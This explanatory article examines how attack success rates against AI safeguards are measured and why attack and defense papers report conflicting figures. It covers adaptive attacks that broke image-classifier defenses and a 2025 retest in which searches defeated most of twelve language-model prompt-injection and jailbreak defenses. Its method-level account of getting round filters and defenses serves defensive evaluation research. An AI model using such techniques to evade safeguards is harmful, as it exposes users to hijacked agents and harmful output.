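# What Contradictory Attack and Defense Results Reveal About AI Safety Measurement

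## What attack success rates measure and when two results conflict

Attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, is the usual measure of how well an AI system's safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. Researchers generally read a lower rate as a sign of a safer system. Different teams can get very different rates for the same safeguard. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) presented a language model trained to resist one kind of attack and reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, a public test. A few months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reported an ASR of 96% for the same model on the same test.

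Pairs of figures like this one are common. Attack papers, whose main claim is that an attack works, often report success rates near 100%, while defense papers, whose main claim is that a safeguard works, often report rates near zero. Whether two rates conflict depends on what each one estimates, so the gap alone doesn't show that one side made a mistake or that the test fails to measure safety.

### Attacks, benchmarks and judges

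A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who hides instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the model act against the user's wishes. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models connected to tools that can send messages or change files. A defense against one type of attack does not necessarily help with the other. Chen and colleagues built their model to resist prompt injection and state that it cannot prevent jailbreaks.

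A benchmark is a standard set of requests or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks for an agent, such as reading a landlord's notice and adjusting a rent payment. AgentDojo pairs each one with several malicious tasks that an attacker might want the agent to perform instead, for a total of 949 pairs.

A judge, which may be a person, a list of words or another model, must also decide whether each attack worked. This is easy in AgentDojo, because a program can check whether the agent took the attacker's action. With jailbreaks, the judge has to decide whether a text gives real help with a harmful request, and judges get this wrong often enough to change the results.

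The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts how many of the attacker's goals were achieved, not how many individual attacks succeeded. These two counts can give very different rates. In a public competition that Nasr and colleagues held to test several defenses, only 0.3% of the submissions to one challenge succeeded. But participants beat every challenge, so a rate that counted goals would be 100%.

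### When two results contradict each other

An ASR depends on at least six things. Write it as

s(a, d, m, R, j, b)

where a is the attack, d the defense, m the model, R the set of requests, j the judge and b the attempt budget, meaning the number of responses an attacker may collect for one request before it counts as a failure. One exact combination of all six is a cell. Two results contradict each other, strictly speaking, only if they concern the same cell and differ by more than chance would explain. Change any of the six and s may take a different value without inconsistency.

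Most published conflicts do not pass this test, and the 2% and 96% do not pass it either. Chen and colleagues tried one fixed attack, a template that comes with AgentDojo, on all 949 pairs. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that revised its attack in light of the model's responses, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 pairs. Even the defense differed a little. Chen and colleagues had the software repeat the user's request after the untrusted material, and the 96% comes from a run without that repetition. (With the repetition the search did slightly better, at 99%.)

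Comparing the teams' most similar tests is more instructive. Nasr and colleagues also ran the fixed template against the model, and it succeeded 5% of the time without the repetition and 4% with it. On 80 pairs, a gap of two percentage points from the original result is one or two cases. So the teams agree about the template and disagree only about an attack that Chen and colleagues had not run.

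### Worst-case success

Few people would adopt a defense because it stops one template. They want to know how it will fare against attackers who can try something else. To put that in the same notation, let A be the set of all attacks that the attacker could use, given the attacker's access and resources. Worst-case success is then

W(d, m, R, j, b) = the maximum of s(a, d, m, R, j, b) over every attack a in A.

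The measured success rate of any attack in A is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate W, because W is the maximum over all attacks in A. This is true of rates from both attack and defense papers. More failed attacks do not establish an upper bound unless the tester has tried every attack in A.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues that a successful attack shows that an image classifier is vulnerable on a given image, but a failed attack leaves open whether a different one would have worked. He imagines a defense with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The defense has failed despite the two good results, because attackers will choose the third attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Testers cannot try every possible input,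 since there are more strings of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) than particles in the known universe.

The two AgentDojo figures can therefore both be correct. Each is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, so if the 96% result is valid, the 2% result adds no information about the worst case.

A defense paper can itself report the higher attack success rate. On another benchmark, with 208 samples, Chen and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded against their model 0.5% of the time. They then ran an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defense under test, which used the model's internal workings to guide its search. It succeeded 47.1% of the time. They now write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

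One condition on the bound is that the attack must belong to A, and people can reasonably disagree about which attacks do. Che and colleagues tested methods that try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. One method reduced a model's score on a set of multiple-choice questions from 70% to 26%. The best of five attacks that altered only the input raised the score to 28%, while an attack that altered the model itself raised it to 66%. The 66% counts against the method if attackers can download the model and modify it. If they can only send it messages, the relevant lower bound is still 28%, and an untested attack might exceed it.

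For image classifiers, researchers often define A with a formula, such as a limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel. No comparable formula covers everything a person might write to a chatbot. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks and defenses for language models is making no progress, partly because the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones.

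An attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Nasr and colleagues used 80 pairs from three of AgentDojo's task areas and left out its banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. Their search succeeded on about 77 of the 80, or 96%. If those pairs are among the 949 that Chen and colleagues used, the rate for all 949 is at least 77 out of 949, or about 8%, even in the implausible case that every other attack fails. Concluding that the rate is near 96% requires assuming that the 80 pairs resemble the rest, which seems likely but does not follow from the arithmetic.

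Attackers need not use the same attack for every request, so the maximum can be too low unless A includes strategies that switch between attacks. Goodfellow gives the example of two images and two attacks, where each attack works on a different image. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so a paper that reports the most successful attack will report 50%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds on both. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different image, the best single attack has a success rate of 1/n, while the attacks together have a rate of 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends calculating success for each example, over all the attacks tested, instead of for each attack. This assumes that the attacker can make several tries, which is not always true. A company might, for instance, ban an account that seems to be experimenting.

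W takes the worst case over attacks but still averages over requests. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) raises a similar problem for image classifiers, where 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the examples that are easiest to attack. A defense with a W of 2% could still fail every time on the 2% of requests that would do the most damage.

A mathematical proof can provide an upper bound on attack success. For some image classifiers, researchers have proved that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. For language models, Che and colleagues offer a weaker substitute. In their experiments, attacks that retrained a model on a few examples generally did better than the best attacks on its inputs, so success under retraining might serve as a cautious estimate of how well future input attacks could do. This is only an observed pattern,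 though, and a new input attack could outperform retraining.

The 2% may be a good forecast for the many real attackers who copy a template from the internet, so a defender might object that the worst case is too harsh a standard. Nasr and colleagues grant that some of the filters they defeated are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The objection is fair, but it narrows the original claim to a particular population of attackers, and the defender then needs evidence that this population behaves as described. Their attacks are also unlikely to stay the same, because people who copy templates will copy new ones when the old ones stop working.

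### Construct validity and reliability

Whether an attack succeeds does not always show whether safety has failed, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. Psychologists have useful terms for this problem. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that a test tries to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same number.

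A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a mathematics test has long, convoluted questions. Pupils who read poorly will do badly, and they will do badly again if they retake it next week, so the scores are stable. But the test partly measures reading, and Cronbach and Meehl observe that if the pupils' errors come from misreading the questions, a low score no longer means what the teacher thought it meant.

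Something similar happens with ASR. In the experiments for *DefenseComposer* (2026), a small Llama model with no defense had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo, but it also completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. In a log from one of its failures, the model wrote out a plan in prose instead of the fixed-format command the software required, so no tool ran. An agent that fails this way can't carry out an attacker's instructions to use tools, so its ASR is low whether or not it would resist the attack.

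Invalid measurement of this kind can reverse a comparison between defenses. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one they had trained using an earlier method, SecAlign. The SecAlign model did better on ASR in AgentDojo, with 0% against 1.9%, but it completed only 6.2% of the ordinary tasks, against 84.5% for theirs. According to Chen and colleagues, SecAlign's training had taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. The last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model then produced no output.

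Cronbach and Meehl also argued that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct itself, and an investigator cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. They give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open assault on other people, and the other includes hostility that a person represses. The same evidence may convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. "Robust" is ambiguous in the same way in research on AI safeguards. A defense that stops every known attack is robust in one sense, but an attacker may still be able to break it easily with a new one.

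### Conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues turn these ideas into a framework for attack success rates. They distinguish four levels, from a vague idea to a number.

| Level | Contents | Example from a prompt injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | A broad idea whose meaning is open to dispute | The agent is safe to use |
| Probabilistic threat model | Criteria for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works | An attacker who controls one document tries to make the agent act against its user |
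| Protocol | The actual requests, attacks, judge and method of combining attempts | 949 pairs of tasks, one template, a check for the malicious action |
| Observed rate | The result of running the protocol | 1.9% |

The threat model is the level that papers most often skip. It defines the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack, under the stated conditions, achieves a goal drawn from the stated distribution. The observed ASR is an estimate of that probability.

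Errors can occur between any two levels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining harmful behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, but it has nothing to do with safety. The mistake is between the background concept and the threat model, so improving the protocol will not fix it. In other cases, the threat model is sensible but the protocol measures it badly.

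Under the framework, comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare for the purpose at hand. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. With enough patients, this would be good evidence that the new treatment prolongs life. But if the 65% were the survival rate after two years and the 40% were still the rate after three, the comparison would not make sense, because some of the patients alive at two years will die in the third. A larger trial would make the estimates more precise without correcting this problem.

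Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak research often compares attack success rates measured in different ways. Some papers count a request as a success if any of hundreds of responses is harmful, while others generate only one response per request. Some choose a different attack for each request, and others apply a single attack to all of them, the distinction that Goodfellow's example of the two images illustrates. Some test an attack on the requests used to develop it, and others use new requests. The same term can also refer to different measures. One paper uses "Top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack for each request, and another uses it for the rate of the best single attack.

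The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate must accurately measure its own estimand. Among other things, the requests must really be harmful and the judge must not favor one system over another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. When sent to models without any attack, these requests had "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. A high success rate is weak evidence of danger when the requests are not clearly harmful, and some of these were not. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two, with the other seven borderline.

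A shared benchmark does not guarantee that both conditions are met. If developers train a new version of a model on the benchmark's questions, the old and new versions face the same test, but the new score no longer measures what the old one did. A shared test is also not always necessary. A study of toxic speech in Canada would need different materials in English and French, but it could still compare the two if it applied one definition of toxicity to both.

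By these conditions, comparing the 2% and the 96% as rates is incoherent in roughly the same way as comparing the survival figures, so subtracting one from the other does not measure how much safety the model lost between July and October. But refuting a claim is easier than comparing two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their conditions to existence proofs, which are tests meant to show that a failure can happen. If defenders claim that attackers will almost always fail, one attack that usually succeeds within the limits the defenders set is enough to refute them. Both conditions apply in full if the defenders instead claim that their defense is safer than someone else's.

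## Image classifier defenses that later attacks broke

Contradictory attack and defense results appeared in research on image classifiers years before anyone tested chatbots. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013, papers by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a different answer. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attacker can often reduce even a classifier that outperforms people on ordinary pictures to the accuracy of random guessing.

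To compare defenses, researchers limit how much an attacker may change each image. The most common limit allows each color value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which papers write as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Most of the results below use this limit and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right.

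The agreed measure is robust accuracy. For a classifier f and a limit ε,

robust accuracy = the share of test pictures x for which f answers correctly on every x′ within ε of x.

Researchers can't check every x′ for a large classifier, so they attack each picture and measure the share the classifier still gets right. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, just as an attack's success rate is a lower bound on worst-case success.

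Real attackers could also rotate a picture or cover part of it, so the limit does not describe them realistically. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. Defenders and attackers reported very different numbers even though the limit defined which attacks counted and the correct label determined whether one had succeeded.

### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

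By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then tailored an attack to each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

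Grosse and colleagues and Gong and colleagues each trained a network to detect adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector, every attack succeeded. These attacks required slightly larger changes to the image, increasing the average distance from the original from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. Both sets of results are correct, but only the second measures how the detectors perform against an attacker who knows about them.

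Carlini and Wagner also warned that the most obvious way of targeting a detector often made it look far more robust than it was, so an attack could be adaptive and still weak.

The next re-evaluation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full access to the classifier. The study left out defenses that came with mathematical proofs. Keeping to the limit set in each defense's paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the nine completely and one partially.

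The attacks greatly reduced the defenses' accuracy. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their best methods of transforming a picture before classifying it, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% for a defense by Xie and colleagues that randomly resized pictures, and from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, which was designed to clean pictures before classification. Defense-GAN was only partially broken, keeping 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

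The claims for the other two defenses held up. Both used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack. Some of the defenses that failed had claimed higher accuracy, so ranking the nine papers by their own claims would not have put it first.

### Why a failed search looked like robustness

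Most of the developers had tested their defenses with a search that follows a gradient. A gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would push the classifier toward a mistake. The tester repeatedly changes the picture a little in that direction, staying within the limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier makes a mistake within a set number of steps; otherwise, the tester counts the picture as robust.

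That last inference is sound only if the gradient helps the search find the classifier's mistakes. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses had what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense spoiled the gradient. The images were still easy to attack, but the search could no longer find the mistakes.

Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel therefore usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change can still cross into the next level and alter the classifier's answer, but a search that relies on the gradient cannot detect this. Buckman and colleagues designed an attack to get around this problem and reported 80% accuracy for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial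 training. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient and reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

A defense can also make gradients fail in other ways, even if its designers didn't intend it to. If it makes random choices each time it runs, a gradient calculated for one set of choices may be wrong for the next. If it passes a picture through a very long chain of calculations, the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

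A classifier can even hide its gradient without any defense. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) show how. Let z_i be the score that a classifier gives to class i, p_i the probability it computes from the scores, and y the correct class. Many tests try to increase the quantity −log p_y, whose gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over every other class i.

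When the classifier is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0. Every term is then close to zero, and the computer rounds the result to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The highest score stays highest, so the classifier gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool, but it will appear robust in the test.

Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. They divided its scores by a constant, and the same kind of test then gave a much more accurate result. Their other tests of this model show how large the error can be. The model classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. One gradient search reduced that only to 79.67%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

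In psychological testing terms, these measurements were reliable but not valid. Athalye and colleagues reran Buckman and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding and got the same 80%. Repeating the test would have kept producing that number, because it partly measured the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

### Thirteen defenses tested with adaptive attacks

In response to the criticism, more defense papers included an adaptive attack. Their share rose from close to zero in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether the newer defenses were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences and got around all of them.

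The table gives the results for six of these defenses on CIFAR-10, in most cases with the usual limit. (For ensemble diversity the limit was smaller, at 0.01.)

| Defense | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
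| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated version | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

Some defended models kept some accuracy under later attacks, but often the defense was not the reason. The model underlying mixup inference had 42.5% robust accuracy by itself, and the gain from adding mixup inference shrank from a reported 14-plus points to 1.4. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had lower robust accuracy than adversarial training alone, which exceeded 40% on the same type of network.

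Some of the breaks required little ingenuity. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defense that combines several classifiers, ran its attack for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions.

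Tramèr and colleagues chose papers to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so breaking all thirteen defenses does not show how often defenses fail in general. They did report every defense they had initially selected. The developers of twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a defender should not simply reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Reporting that a defense was tested against an adaptive attack is therefore much less informative than it sounds.

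### Contradictions within a single paper

Readers could have spotted some of these failures without running any experiments. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and each conflicts with an ordering that should hold if the attacks work properly.

The reasoning follows from the definition of worst-case success. Suppose one attacker can use any attack in a set A, and a weaker attacker can use only some of them, a smaller set B. The worst case over A, written W(A), cannot be lower than W(B), because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Now suppose a paper reports a success rate s(A) for the stronger attacker that is lower than the rate s(B) for the weaker one. Then

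s(A) < s(B) ≤ W(B) ≤ W(A).

The stronger attacker must be able to achieve a higher rate than the paper reports. Unless chance variation explains the result, the paper's own numbers show that its main test was too weak.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks, made without access to the model's workings, beat white-box ones | An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information |
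| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | A longer search can keep the result of its first step |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses | An attacker who has the gradient can also guess |
| A larger limit does not increase success | The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does |
| Attacks with no limit succeed less than 100% of the time | The attacker can replace the picture with a different one |

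For the fourth sign, a success rate that falls as the limit grows contradicts the ordering outright, but one that stays level is only suspicious, unless the limit is so large that the attacker should always succeed.

In Buckman and colleagues' own evaluation of thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a different model left it with 67%. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, the classifier's true accuracy under attack could not be above 67%.

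Verma and Swami's paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, half of the full color scale. An attacker with that limit can turn every picture the same middle gray. The classifier must then give every picture the same answer, which will be right about 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes. Accuracy near 40% therefore means the attack was failing. Verma and Swami, however, cited the fall in accuracy at larger limits on the same curve as crucial evidence that their defense did not depend on a spoiled gradient.

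Another of the thirteen defenses was for speech recognition. Its developers tested it against an attack that could add unlimited noise to a recording, and the attack still sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of an error in the evaluation, since enough noise makes any recording unrecognizable.

An adaptive attack should likewise do at least as well as one that ignores the defense, because an attacker who knows about a defense can choose to disregard it. For mixup inference, the reported accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% under an adaptive one. The adaptive attack was stronger, as expected, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the results were too similar and correctly suspected that the adaptive attack was poorly designed.

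These checks can show that a number is wrong but not how wrong. Thermometer encoding's true accuracy was at most 30%, far below the 67% that its developers' figures implied. Passing the checks is also weak evidence of robustness. Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in that paper, which included few results besides detection rates, and then reduced the detection rate to 0%. Testing only one attack at one limit can't produce contradictory results, so the checks favor papers that report less. Comparing numbers across papers, which a later section covers, partly solves this.

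### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack by hand takes skill and time, and defenders who test their own work have little reason to attack it well. Croce and Hein noted that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate defenses incorrectly. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no settings to adjust. A defense fails on an image if any of the four makes the classifier mislabel it.

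Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models from recent defense papers, a set that excluded models with random components. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points. In nine tests of defenses with random components, accuracy was always lower than in the original paper, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

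The corrections also changed the order of the models, which matters more to someone choosing between them. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the two highest claimed robust accuracies were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, those models scored 36.45% and 26.93%, while Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The order changed because the overestimates were largest for some of the models with the highest claims.

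Using several attacks proved important because one model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first of the four attacks but 0% against the second. A paper that used only the first could have mistakenly reported a major advance.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did for k-winners-take-all, a defense that deliberately makes the gradient useless to attackers. One k-winners-take-all model had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, which still suggested that the defense partly worked. But AutoAttack's one black-box attack had left accuracy at 20.44%, lower than the 32.34% left by its best white-box attack, which was one of the warning signs. Croce and colleagues then ran the black-box attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced another version of the defense to 0.16%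 with an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020. Instead of accepting developers' figures, its maintainers run the same attacks with the same limit on the same pictures. In the terms used earlier, they hold most of the cell constant and vary only the model and its defense. AutoAttack also automates an ordering test. If the black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks, it prints a warning that its result may be unreliable. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a stronger outside attack can correct the standard result.

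This reliability came partly from excluding some defenses. RobustBench does not accept classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimization procedure on each picture. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses usually just make the attack harder to run, and that no standard test of them is dependable. That seems reasonable, but it means that the leaderboard cannot show whether an excluded defense works. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors, so it could not directly test any of the ten that Carlini and Wagner studied. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers need not stay within the limit on pixel changes.

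RobustBench remains the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). As of April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 model, from a 2024 conference paper, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Madry and colleagues' model had 44.04% under AutoAttack, and because the test stayed the same, the difference shows real progress. Still, the best model fails on about a quarter of images when they are altered in ways too small to matter to a person. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model reaches only 42.66%. The leaderboard does not include ordinary models, so *VanillaBench* adds them to show how much accuracy on unaltered images developers still give up for robustness.

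The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry shows why the extra column is needed. It is the leading model with an added component called MeanSparse. Under AutoAttack the component appears to help, raising robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack adjusted to MeanSparse lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the model without it. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse raised the leader's score to 44.78% and an adjusted attack cut it to 42.25%. On AutoAttack scores alone, MeanSparse would be first on both lists.

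### Why language models are harder to test

Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on several of these re-evaluations, later wrote *Position* (first posted in 2025) with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang. They argue that language models are harder to evaluate, partly because success has no clean definition. A classifier's answer can be checked against the picture's correct label, but "harmful" has no formal meaning, and even people may be unable to judge it. A non-expert who reads bomb-making instructions, for example, usually can't tell whether they would work.

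Rando and colleagues show that researchers have no shared standard for what counts as a real attack, even when the output is plainly harmful. In their example, a user pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model may output dangerous text, but the user has learned nothing from it.

The pixel limit has no good equivalent for language models either. Image attacks need the limit because a large enough change to a picture also changes the right answer. If someone turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, the classifier is correct to answer "dog". A language model should refuse to help build a weapon however the user phrases the request, so no amount of rewording is clearly too large to count as an attack. Searching for attacks is also harder. Automated searches found better attacks on image classifiers than people did, but in 2025 Rando and colleagues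 judged that people were still better at finding the worst inputs for language models. A fixed set of automated attacks on language models is therefore a less convincing substitute for a determined person than AutoAttack is for image classifiers.

Some researchers argue that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than defending image classifiers, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not classify every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard even to specify what the model must never say, because an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Their case is weaker for prompt injection, where a program can often judge whether an attack succeeded. But the range of possible attacks is just as open-ended there, and weak testing can mislead in the same way, as a 2025 retest of twelve language model defenses found.

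Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific progress study narrower, formally defined problems, as the pixel limit once allowed. Others see the move to messier problems as a sign that the field is finally addressing real security. The record on images is compatible with both positions. Researchers made false claims for years despite having a precise definition, but that definition allowed others to show that the claims were false.

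## Twelve language model defenses retested in 2025

Many developers of language model defenses test them against a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that this practice repeats the mistakes researchers made with image classifiers. They retested twelve defenses with attacks adjusted to each one. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest most of the rates were above 90%.

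### Four groups of defenses

Three of the twelve defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage, found by automated search, that makes the model less likely to answer harmful requests.

The second group retrains the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this to prevent jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it to prevent prompt injection. The third group is four filters, or guardrails: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. Each is a separate classifier that blocks text it flags as an attack.

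The last two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contained instructions it followed. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral one the second time. An action that appears in both runs probably came from the untrusted material, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

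The original tests were often narrow. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variations on one simple attack that told the model to reply with a single keyword. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from over 50% to below 2%. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested four fixed attack templates on AgentDojo and reported average success rates of 0.24% with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B. Other developers ran automated searches for attacks, but according to Nasr and colleagues, they usually took the search methods from earlier work without adapting them and ran them with small budgets.

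### What the retest found

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient searches, attacker models trained by trial and error, searches in which a language model repeatedly revised its attacks, and attacks written by people. For each defense, they chose the methods they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

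| Defense | Earlier success rate | Test behind the earlier rate | Rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | AgentDojo's fixed template, run by the retesters | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | AgentDojo's fixed template, run by the developers | 96% |
| PIGuard | 0% | AgentDojo's fixed template, run by the retesters | 71% |
| MELON, on Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3% | Four fixed templates, run by the developers | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

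The attacks in the retest also reached success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already reported 100% against Circuit Breakers after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. For Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues measured how accurately the model performed an attacker's task instead of its assigned one. Accuracy was over 80%, about the same as for a model with no defense.

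Nasr and colleagues point out that these rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The 1% in the first row is also misleading on its own, because it matches the result for Spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted the template. The results for a single ordinary model, Gemini-2.5 Pro, are easier to interpret.

| Defense added to Gemini-2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed template | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
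|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

(The medians leave out cases in which the search failed.)

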